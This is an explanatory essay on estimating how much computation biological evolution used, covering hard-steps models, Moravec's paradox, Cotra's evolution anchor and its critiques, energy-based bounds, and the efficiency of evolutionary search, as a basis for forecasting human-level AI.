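In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that people appeared on Earth roughly halfway through the Sun's lifetime, a coincidence given that stellar physics and biological evolution have no obvious connection. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* describes the three explanations he considered. Intelligence might typically take about as long to evolve as a star lasts, but there is no apparent reason why it should. It might typically evolve much faster, but then we would expect to find ourselves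 on a younger planet. Carter preferred the third explanation, that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve, so most planets never produce it before their stars burn out. The few that do would tend to produce it late, as Earth did.

He proposed that intelligence took so long to evolve because it required hard steps, which are transitions that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. He first suggested one or two, with the genetic code and the final development of the human brain as candidates. Other popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, and multicellular animals.

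The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with locks. Suppose that many people each have an hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error, and that the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, and you hear only about the successes. In one typical success, the two easiest locks take very little time and the other three take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You couldn't tell from these times which was the 100-hour lock. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would look much the same, because anyone who opened it within the hour must have been quick. So you can learn something from the timing of hard steps about how many there were, but very little about how hard they were.

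If a step has a small constant chance λ of happening per year, the chance that it happens within t years is about λt. For n such steps in sequence, the chance is about (λt)^n ÷ n!, because all of them have to happen, and in only one of the n! possible orders. So the chance of finishing grows as t^n. Among planets that finish within a habitable period of length L, the share that finish by time t is (t ÷ L)^n. On average, these planets have a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the habitable period left after the last step, which is also the average gap between steps.

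Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has about 1.1 billion years left before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable, so L is about 5.6 billion years.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth | Average time left over (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2,800 |
| 3 | 52% | 1,400 |
| 7 | 21.6% | 700 |
| 20 | 1.3% | 270 |
| 100 | 0.00000003% | 55 |

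Hanson's model gives 21% for seven steps, so seven steps are compatible with what we see, though a hundred are not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect published estimates that include four steps and five or six steps, as well as one analysis that could not rule out as many as twelve.

The model also limits how many hard steps can be recent. If there were seven and the last was the appearance of humans, the other six would be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees would be 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that there was at most one hard step in that time.

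This helps the evolutionary argument, because the early steps are the easiest for engineers to skip. But Shulman warns that an early hard step, such as the appearance of a neural architecture that happens to scale well, might be easy to overlook.

### Hard steps in a hurry

The limit on recent hard steps depends on steps being permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall drop this assumption by adding catastrophes that can undo steps. A lineage at a vulnerable stage must then take the next step before a catastrophe arrives, so in histories where all the steps are completed, the vulnerable ones come close together however hard they are.

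In one version of the model, each step takes a thousand habitable lifetimes on average, and more complex life is easier to wipe out. The steps then come closer together towards the present. At the highest catastrophe rate tested in this version, the final transition faces a hundred catastrophes per habitable lifetime, or one every 56 million years for Earth. The transition before it faces a third of that rate, and the one before that a ninth. Evolutionary dead ends, in which a design that can't be improved takes over the niche, have a similar effect. Several of the changes of the past 500 million years could therefore be hard steps that the simpler model would exclude.

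The strength of this objection depends on the real rate of catastrophes. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered it and thought that plausible rates would greatly weaken it, because longer periods also allow more chances to finish the steps. The evidence from crows and elephants is also relevant, because if several lineages have large brains, a catastrophe has to eliminate all of them to undo that progress.

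Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate how long each of a fixed list of transitions (the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sex, and intelligence) would typically take, given when it happened on Earth. Their prior spreads probability evenly across orders of magnitude, from about the division time of a fast bacterium to 10^10 billion years. This prior puts 18% probability on rates that give Earth a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Including the dates of all four transitions lowers that probability to 0.03%.

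This seems to count strongly against the luck premise, but how strongly depends heavily on the prior. The dates rule out very fast transitions, but they can't distinguish a transition that typically takes a trillion years from one that takes a million times longer. The probability of extremely slow transitions therefore depends on how much the prior gave them. Still, only a very restrictive prior gives a favorable result. With three transitions, the ceiling on the typical transition time would have to drop to about 40 billion years to put even 10% of the probability on rates that give intelligence a better than one in ten chance of evolving.

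The implications for AI depend on which transitions were improbable. Engineers can skip the origin of life, cells with nuclei and probably sex. Because the selection effect hides how hard each step was, the calculation can't show whether the improbability comes mostly from those steps or from the evolution of intelligence.

### An Earth without hard steps

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. People usually suspect that a transition was hard because it seems to have happened only once, but there are other possible reasons for that. One is that evidence of other cases has disappeared. The photosynthetic organelles of plants and algae come from a bacterium that another cell captured over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this event was unique. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something similar only 90 to 140 million years ago. It has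 just three known photosynthetic species. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, probably nobody would know the event had happened twice.

The first lineage to make a transition may also fill the niche and keep others out, or change the planet so that no other lineage can repeat the transition. Photosynthesis, for instance, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

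Carter asked why humans evolved so late and found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed us. Mills and colleagues say earth scientists can easily think of a cause. People need an atmosphere with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which Earth reliably had only from about 400 million years ago, after 91% of its history had passed.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If the rise of oxygen was a lucky event, a geological hard step replaces the biological ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had earlier tested an oxygen delay in their own model, and still put over 60% probability on rates at which intelligence has less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving. They also insist that a rival explanation has to account for the long wait before each transition, not just the last. Mills and colleagues propose environmental causes for each wait,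 but concede that the oxygen level early animals needed is essentially unknown.

This disagreement may matter less to the evolutionary argument than it seems to. Suppose that the period available for the later steps began 400 million years ago and has 1.1 billion years left. People would then have appeared 27% of the way through it. By Hanson's formula, 27% of successful planets would be at least this early if the period contained one hard step, 7% if it contained two and 2% if it contained three. A late start therefore makes it less likely that the evolution of brains required several hard steps, unless catastrophes sped it up.

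### From a trait's age to its difficulty

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes at length, Moravec inferred that abstract thought might be easy to engineer because it evolved recently. He observed that computers could do well at checkers and intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. Other AI researchers have repeated this observation ever since, calling it Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that a billion years of evolution had gone into the senses and movement, whereas abstract thought was "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old".

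Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that natural selection will have highly optimised a skill only if it is old and also made a large difference to reproduction. Communication is old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Communicating well brought little advantage as long as other members of the species were bad at it. He also suggests that people differ little in highly optimised skills, which gives a rough way to recognise them. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another.

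From this, Erdil predicted that AI would relatively soon automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, along with software engineering, digital art and much of management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate.

Two years later, his predictions for mathematics and software look good. By July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

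Vision, a very old skill, fits the pattern less well. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that it was a standard example of something hard for computers until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. Self-driving cars now use machine vision on public roads.

A computer can check a proof more easily than it can judge a legal argument. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that the availability of such quick, accurate feedback may limit AI reasoning, in which case biology has little to do with it. Erdil also considers the amount of training data important. Since mathematics and software have plenty of text or automatic checks, and plumbing has neither, his successful predictions don't show that evolutionary age caused the difference in AI performance.

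AI researchers also seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out such tasks can make the abilities of people and machines seem more different than they are.

Even if the inference is broadly right, it only shows that abstract thought was a small addition to an ape's brain. Moravec believed that reasoning works because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. An engineer without an equivalent of that knowledge can't assume that adding abstract thought will be easy.

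### How much luck adds to the cost

Estimates such as Cotra's 10^41 FLOP are based on evolution on Earth, which did produce intelligence. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence with that much computation, an engineer who repeats the search once will probably fail. The simplest correction is to multiply the estimate by a million, as if the engineer had to simulate a million planets.

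In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil at first worried that this problem might make the estimate worthless, because in an infinite universe the chance of success could be arbitrarily small. One reply was that running many searches in parallel and keeping the best is much less useful than running a single search for longer. Erdil found that the hard-steps model makes this idea precise. In that model, the chance of success grows as t^n, where t is time and n is the number of hard steps, so a modest increase in time can make up for a very small chance of success.

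He estimated the odds using Hanson's model of civilisations that expand through space, which implies that they start about a billion light years apart. A region of that size contains about 10^20 planets, so the chance that a given planet produces such a civilisation within ten billion years is about 10^-20. If there are n hard steps, the search would have to run 10^(20/n) times as long to make success likely. That is 10^2 times as long with ten hard steps, 10^10 times with two, and 10^20 times with one.

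Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimate that Erdil's correction would add between zero and six orders of magnitude to Cotra's figure, bringing it to at most 10^47 FLOP. Six orders of magnitude corresponds to slightly more than three hard steps, near the low end of the three-to-twelve range they take from Hanson.

The argument for making no correction is that everything relevant to general intelligence developed within the last ten million years, too quickly to include a hard step. If a hard step had begun with the apes of that time and could have happened at any point in the next 1.1 billion years, the chance of it happening within ten million years would be about 1%. But this calculation assumes that the wait began with those apes. If earlier animals could have started evolving toward general intelligence in a similar way,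 the wait was much longer. And if catastrophes were frequent, even a very hard step could have happened quickly.

The correction is also about the same however many of the hard steps engineers would have to repeat, and they avoid it only if they can skip all of them. If n equally hard steps together have a chance of 10^-20, each has a chance of 10^(-20/n), so a search that runs 10^(20/n) times as long will probably complete any of them.

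The correction could exceed six orders of magnitude, however, and approach twenty if one step in the evolution of brains was far harder than all the others. We couldn't detect such a step from its timing, for the same reason that Hanson's million-year lock looks like the rest. At the growth rate of effective compute in Cotra's forecast, twenty extra orders of magnitude would delay human-level AI by about thirty-six years, while six would delay it by about eleven.

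## Estimates of how much computation evolution used

Any correction for luck multiplies an estimate of the computation evolution used, so the corrected figure can't be more reliable than the estimate. Nobody can measure that computation directly. Forecasters have inferred it from the number of nerve cells alive at one time, the number of atoms in living things and the energy in sunlight, and their totals differ by about twenty orders of magnitude.

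### Counting nerve cells

Shulman and Bostrom first ask which parts of evolution an engineer would have to repeat. Most organisms are single cells without a nucleus. About 5 × 10^30 of them are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. But much of natural selection may have gone into the molecules that supply cells with energy, and an engineer could skip that work because computers can run on mains electricity. If the key ideas for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and involves far fewer organisms.

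The estimate counts neurons rather than animals because bigger brains take more computation to simulate. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and a honeybee almost a million, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Assuming that every insect has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, errs on the high side and gives 10^24 neurons. Multiplying by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans) brings the total to 10^25. Before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with under 10^11 neurons each, so they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

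Insects account for much of the estimated computation. They aren't our ancestors, but they are included because a search also has to spend computation on candidates that don't succeed. A programmer who reran evolution from a worm wouldn't know in advance which of its descendants would eventually produce something like people.

The amount of computation needed per second to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. The table's third column multiplies this amount by 10^25 neurons, and by 10^9 because Shulman and Bostrom want to fit a billion years of evolution into one year of computing. The last column multiplies the resulting rate by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

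| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units (cheapest version) | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple single neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments (dearest version) | 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

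Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of that range matches their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low. Getting 10^31 would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, which is a thousandth of the computation used by the least demanding model they mention.

Correcting the slip strengthens their conclusion. They write that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper computing, would not close the gap between these figures and the fastest supercomputer of the day, which ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. At the pace they cite, 6.7 years per order of magnitude, a century adds fifteen orders of magnitude. That would just about reach 10^31 but would be a thousand times too small for 10^34.

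The choice of a one-year run affects only the rate. A ten-year run could use a machine a tenth as fast and reach the same total. The total, in the last column, is the figure to compare with Cotra's 10^41.

Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from neuroscience. A hundredfold error in the number of insects would matter much less than the gap between the lowest and highest estimates of the computation needed to simulate a neuron, which is ten orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry and electrical activity a simulation has to include before intelligence could evolve in it.

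### The evolution anchor

Cotra multiplies three numbers: the time since the first neurons, the number of animals alive at any one time, and the computation each animal's nervous system performs per second.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

| Input | What supports it | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 seconds | A database of evolutionary dates, which puts the origin of animals about 600 million years ago | That neurons appeared at about the same time |
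| 10^21 animals | An estimate that 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive today | That the number was similar throughout the period, and that nematodes can stand in for all animals |
| 10^4 FLOP/s per animal | The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses | That each synapse performs about one operation per second |

Only the date and the synapse figures are close to measurements. Six hundred million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, so rounding to 10^16 understates the time by a factor of about two, which is too small to matter here.

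Cotra uses a worm as the average animal after comparing the total computation of the smallest and largest brains. She estimates that today's seven billion people (her figure) together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and that nematodes perform about 10^25. But there were very few people for nearly all of evolutionary history, while tiny animals have probably always been abundant. She says she has not investigated the inputs very thoroughly, and has spent less time thinking about the comparison with evolution than about any of her other biological comparisons.

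The weakest assumption is that each synapse performs one operation per second. Legg assumes a hundred signals per second at each synapse in the human brain, and the same rate in the worm would raise the total to nearly 10^43. Published estimates for the human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, and Cotra uses 10^15. If estimates for worms are equally uncertain, the total could be between 10^38 and 7 × 10^47.

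Cotra's total is close to the lowest corrected total from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, but this is partly a coincidence, because she assumes fewer neurons than they do and more computation per neuron. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so her estimate for the worm's nervous system works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, simulating their 10^25 neurons for a billion years would take about 10^43 FLOP.

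### The world around the brains

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere argues that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate animals' surroundings as well as their neurons, because neurons respond to what an animal sees, touches and smells. He compares this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Simulating its games requires a board as well as the neural network that chooses the moves. Leaving out the surroundings matters to him because he accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people, and he had found that a particularly forceful reason to expect AI.

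He gives two examples of how much computation a simulated world might need. The video game Minecraft needs a home computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion weather-forecasting supercomputer runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Ahuja and Schmidt turn examples like these into totals. Running the Minecraft computer for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the weather, they use an older machine, the Earth Simulator, with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and get at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP. They describe the period as a billion years, which is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so both totals should be three times higher. But the weather total should also be reduced, because the Earth Simulator took only 1,518 seconds to simulate a day of weather and could have simulated a billion years in about 18 million years. Both corrections are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP. Even Sempere's newer weather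 computer, running for the full billion years, would add only 2 × 10^33 FLOP.

These figures cover very little, though. The Minecraft computer runs a world for one player, and the weather model has no animals in it. If simulating the environment took as much computation as simulating the brains, 10^25 FLOP/s, including it would only double the total. That would be enough to run one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface, which is about 5 × 10^14 square metres. But if each of the 10^21 worms needed its own Minecraft computer, the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP in total, or fifty million times as much as the brains. A worm surely needs a much less detailed world than a person playing Minecraft, but the total still depends heavily on whether the computation grows with the size of the world or with the number of animals acting in it.

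It is also unclear how detailed the world has to be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence might evolve. They considered including only what human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microbes, which have influenced human evolution. They also considered a smaller planet, which would have fewer habitats and organisms, and therefore fewer mutations. They gave up partly because such choices turn an estimate of what evolution used into a guess about what a simpler version might need.

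### DNA and atoms

Cotra mentions another possible omission. For early animals with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the DNA in living things at about 5 × 10^37 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. Cells use DNA by transcribing it, copying stretches of it into the related molecule RNA, and the copying enzyme moves at about 30 letters per second. Multiplying the two numbers gives a potential speed of about 10^39 letters per second for all life. Animals have slightly less than 1% of the DNA, so their share is about 10^37 letters per second. Over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^53, twelve orders of magnitude more than the evolution anchor.

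This is an extreme maximum because it would require an enzyme at every letter at once, and cells transcribe only part of their DNA at any time. Landenmark and colleagues cite a figure of about 25% of genes transcribed in active laboratory bacteria and expect much less in nature. Copying a letter is also a different operation from multiplying two numbers. Much transcription only keeps skin, muscle and gut cells alive, and an engineer can ignore it. But the genes that build and adjust a brain do matter, and even if transcribing them accounts for only a billionth of the maximum, it would add far more operations than Cotra counts for the neurons.

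*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* includes everything, down to the atoms, in its count of evolution's computation. When a person learns, neural activity changes the brain, so it is a natural thing to count. Evolution changes DNA, and a neuron's firing affects which DNA survives only by affecting whether the animal survives and reproduces. Heartbeats and the weather also affect survival and reproduction, so the essay concludes that neurons have no special status in the count.

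The essay's calculation assumes 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, multiplies by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment, and counts one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. The essay gives results of 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, but these inputs actually yield 10^44 atoms and 10^60 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt also arrive at 10^60. The corrected total is still nineteen orders of magnitude higher than Cotra's.

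The factor of 10^6 is arbitrary, and one operation per atom per second is much too low. Each atom's movement depends on the atoms around it, so the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms. Molecular simulations also usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. At one operation per atom per step, the total would be 10^75 operations.

The argument about DNA is a valid objection to calling 10^41 "the computation done by evolution". But an engineer may not have to simulate everything that affected natural selection. A simulated brain, for example, doesn't need a heart to supply it with blood. The environment is harder to leave out, because a brain can't show whether it is intelligent without something to perceive and act on.

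### A cheaper world than nature's

In response to the objection that simulated evolution would need a realistic environment, Shulman and Bostrom argue that nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Programmers already develop AI in very simple worlds, such as games and symbolic mathematics. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, whereas natural environments also reward fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. They add that testing a candidate well might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a natural lifespan, in which case even the estimate based on neurons is too high.

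They also consider giving the candidates robot bodies in the real world, so that, as in evolution, no computation would be needed to simulate the physics. But robots move in real time, so repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years, and somebody would have to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

The reply makes the extreme totals irrelevant to most practical plans, because hardly anyone would try to evolve a mind by tracking every atom on a planet. However, it also gives up the main attraction of an estimate from evolution, which is that evolution in nature's environment is known to have produced human intelligence at least once. Nobody has shown that a world of games and theorems would do the same, however long the search ran. A programmer could choose a world that takes little computation to simulate but turns out to reward only skill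 at those games, and more computation wouldn't fix that.

So rerunning evolution with less computation is less certain to succeed, unless the designer knows which features of nature to keep. Ahuja and Schmidt make a related distinction between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need to simulate something like it with modern technology. They note that critics of the evolution anchor often don't say which they mean. Cotra's total mixes the two, because it includes as many animals as nature had but leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment.

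### A limit from sunlight

Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, suggests bounding evolution's computation by the energy available to life, nearly all of which comes from the Sun. Because computation takes energy, this gives a limit without counting animals.

His argument uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the erasure of information. Erasing one bit, the smallest unit of information, releases at least a certain amount of heat, and this minimum is proportional to the temperature. A given amount of energy can therefore pay for only so many erasures. As Ahuja and Schmidt set it out, the calculation goes like this:

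1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules per year.
2. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. The energy budget could pay for about 10^47 erasures per year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, where each erasure costs a hundred times as much. This removes two orders of magnitude.
4. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
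5. Real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy, which removes four or five.
6. Most of the energy plays no part in evolution, which removes two or three.

Together, the reductions lower the total by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP per year. Erdil estimates 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

This method's strength is that physicists know how much sunlight the Earth receives, and the principle holds however neurons work. Erdil says in the discussion below his post that a loose bound like this is easier to justify than a tight one when nobody understands the computation well. But the physics strictly implies only the limit reached after step 3, about 10^54 erasures over a billion years. The last three reductions are rough guesses, and they lower that limit by nine orders of magnitude to the figure he uses.

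### An estimate that seems to be missing a billion years

Ahuja and Schmidt try to improve on Erdil's bound by using a more realistic rate of converting energy into computation. They divide the energy a human body uses by the computation its brain performs, then apply that rate to the Earth's energy. Most sunlight heats air, water and rock without processing any information, so people should turn energy into FLOP more efficiently than average. The method should therefore overestimate the total, so its result can serve as an upper bound. They get an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP and a best guess of about 2 × 10^37. If they count only the brain's energy use instead of the whole body's, the upper bound rises to 6 × 10^40.

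These results appear to be totals for only one year of evolution. Otherwise they would be useful, since they are lower than Cotra's 10^41 and come from an independent method. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses energy at a rate of about 100 watts. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP uses 10^-13 joules. The Earth's 4 × 10^24 joules per year would then power 4 × 10^37 FLOP per year, which is twice the best guess even before multiplying by the number of years.

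Their results for Landauer's principle show the same thing. The highest, 6 × 10^46, is close to the 10^47 erasures that Erdil's method gives for a single year, and the lowest, 6 × 10^35, is close to the 10^36 FLOP it gives for the same period.

Multiplying by a billion years turns the upper bound of 2 × 10^40 into 2 × 10^49, and the best guess into 2 × 10^46. Both are higher than Erdil's 10^45 and much higher than Cotra's total, so the revision doesn't lower the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as a draft and warned that they might not have fully checked it.

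Their best guess also treats human bodies as having used much more of the Earth's energy than life ever did. Applying Erdil's reduction for energy that plays no part in evolution would lower the estimate to between 2 × 10^43 and 2 × 10^44 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt raise a more basic problem with every version of the energy method, which is that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. A computer that tracked every molecule in a breaking wave would have to calculate the forces between them over and over, and would use vastly more energy than the wave had. The Earth's energy therefore limits how much computing brains could have done, but not how much a computer would have to do to reproduce the Earth. This is how the total for atoms can be 10^60 and the energy-based total 10^45, even though both cover the same planet and period.

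### The designs that evolution could try

All these estimates are of the computation needed to run a search, on the assumption that somebody knows how to set it up. Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's forecast that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, says that rerunning evolution would take at least three additional things, including an environment and a connection between the brains and that environment, with any body parts the animals need to sense and act. Given the state of virtual reality, she doesn't expect either of these to delay AI, though she thinks running them could take a significant share of the computation.

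The third is a space of designs to search, which Lin sees as a deeper difficulty. In the earlier example of the six stones, a programmer can be sure that the answer is among the 64 strings. For brains, Lin thinks that evolution searched a space much larger than that of the AI methods of 2020, and one that researchers "don't even know how to specify". Brains have complicated networks in which signals run both forwards and backwards. Their activity seems to follow more complicated rules from moment to moment than that of artificial neural networks. Their structure also changes during an animal's life, whereas the structure of an artificial network is usually fixed before training starts.

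The computation needed to try every design in the set would be a real upper bound, though an extremely large one, but we can't calculate it without knowing what the set contains. If a programmer picks a set that doesn't contain a human-level mind, the search will fail whether it uses 10^41 FLOP or 10^60.

The genome and the chemistry of growing embryos determine which designs a mutation can produce. This machinery also evolved, and much of it is older than neurons. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues that the organisation of the genome is a valuable way of representing designs for an evolutionary search. If Baum is right, an estimate that counts only evolution since the first neurons leaves out some of the evolution that made brains easy to improve. An engineer would have to copy the result of that earlier evolution, find a substitute for it, or use more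 computation to evolve it again.

One can answer that engineers could search a different set of designs from evolution's, as long as it contains a human-level mind and the search is feasible. Artificial neural networks may well be such a set. But the evidence for that would have to come from experience with those networks, because they played no part in animal evolution.

### The totals compared

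The table uses the corrected figures. Totals for the environment exclude the brains.

| Method | Total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in all animals, from cheapest to dearest model | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP | Nobody knows how much detail is necessary |
| Worm-sized nervous systems (the evolution anchor) | 10^41 FLOP | Leaves out bodies, DNA and surroundings |
| One simple game world or weather model | 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more | May be far too small or too crude |
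| One game computer per worm | 5 × 10^48 FLOP | Probably much too detailed for a worm |
| Transcription of all animal DNA | 10^53 letters | An extreme maximum, and not in FLOP |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | 10^60 FLOP | Price per atom is much too low |
| Sunlight, with Erdil's reductions | 10^45 FLOP | Doesn't cover the cost of simulating nature |
| Sunlight, at the human body's rate | 2 × 10^46 FLOP, at most 2 × 10^49 | The same, and counts energy that life never used |

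None of these estimates is a true upper bound on the computation needed to build human-level AI, because none is certain to be enough. The total for atoms comes closest to including everything, but it assumes too little computation per atom, and even with the right amount, a rerun of evolution might fail through bad luck. The other totals also assume that somebody has found a good enough environment and a suitable set of designs.

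Cotra treats her own figure as a soft upper limit. She estimates about a 10% chance that AI built with 2020 methods would need more computation than the evolution anchor implies. She thinks 25% is defensible but doesn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

Her main reason is how much AI systems had already learned with very little computation by evolution's standards. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her estimate of evolution's speed, animals performed that much computation in less than a second. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Its training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about two seconds of computation for the worms. Two seconds of evolution wouldn't have improved a worm at all, but a similar amount of computation was enough to train GPT-4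 to write essays and computer programs.

The comparison is good evidence that engineers can produce useful abilities with vastly less computation than animals used while evolving, which makes 10^41 FLOP look like a generous allowance. That may still not be enough, because AlphaStar and GPT-4 were both well short of human-level AI, and the abilities they lacked might have been the ones that needed the most computation.

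## Mathematical results on the efficiency of natural selection as a search

A well-designed search should need less computation than evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste that they think a programmer could avoid fairly easily. Much natural selection acts on traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. A lineage can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the design worse even though a much better one exists further away. Evolution also makes no use of patterns among mutations, so when one fails, similar ones don't become any rarer.

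As far as they know, avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. At the growth rate in Cotra's forecast, the difference between 5 and 25 amounts to about thirty-six years.

The top of the range, a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude, can't apply to the lowest estimates of evolution's computation. It would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^16, which by her own estimate would run one human brain for ten seconds, hardly enough to test a single candidate. The highest neuron-based total, 4 × 10^51, would fall to 4 × 10^26, which is at least conceivable.

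### A hidden string of 100 bits

A much simpler problem shows what determines the size of the saving. A searcher has to find an unknown string of 100 bits (zeros and ones), and learns after each guess how many of the bits are correct.

There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A searcher who ignores the scores and tries the strings in order may need that many guesses.

Mutation with selection does far better. The program starts with a random string and copies it, flipping each bit with a probability of 1%. It keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original, and repeats. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, show that for n bits this takes about e × n × ln n guesses on average, where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 bits, that is about 1,250, and the next term in their formula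 lowers it to about 1,070. The program needs many of these guesses to correct the last few bits. When only one bit is wrong, a copy has to flip that bit and leave the other 99 unchanged, which happens about once in 270 copies.

Someone who tests the bits one at a time needs at most 101 guesses. They score any string first, then flip each of the 100 bits in turn, keeping a flip if the score rises. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) proves the same limit for a version of this method that stores only two strings at a time.

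The best methods need even fewer guesses, on the order of n ÷ log n, according to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018). They change many bits at once and combine the answers, much as players do in the code-breaking game Mastermind.

Selection reduces the number of guesses needed from 10^30 to about 10^3, and testing the bits one at a time reduces it only to about 10^2. We therefore cannot infer how much better a designer would do than selection from how much better selection does than blind guessing.

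Variations on the problem give rough prices for the kinds of waste that Shulman and Bostrom list:

- **Repeated failures.** About 37% of the copies are identical to the original, and many others retry flips that have already failed. Avoiding all this saves a factor of about ten.
- **Irrelevant traits.** If the 100 bits that matter are among 10,000 that all affect the score, getting every bit right takes about 230,000 guesses, or some 200 times as many.
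- **Unused patterns.** If the string consists of the same ten bits repeated ten times, a searcher who knows this can find it in 11 guesses, by flipping all ten copies of a bit together.
- **Local optima.** Suppose the score is the number of *wrong* bits, except that the correct string gets the highest score of all. Selection then leads to the string with every bit wrong. From there, only flipping all 100 bits at once will help, and the chance of that is one in 10^200.

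Hwang and colleagues mention functions on which mutation with selection takes about n^n guesses, far more than trying every string would take. A designer who suspects that a function is of this kind can try the opposite of the string that selection favours.

Suppose instead that the searcher learns only whether the whole string is correct. As with the stones scored only as "balanced" or "not balanced", selection cannot favor one failed attempt over another, so the copies drift at random. The best strategy is to avoid repeating a guess, which cuts the expected number of guesses by a factor of about two. Doerr explains that, for this problem, methods that adapt to earlier answers do no better than methods that fix all their guesses in advance.

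| What the score is | Every string in turn | Mutation with selection | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct bits | up to 10^30 | about 1,070 | 101 |
| Number of wrong bits, but highest for the correct string | up to 10^30 | about 10^200 | 102 |
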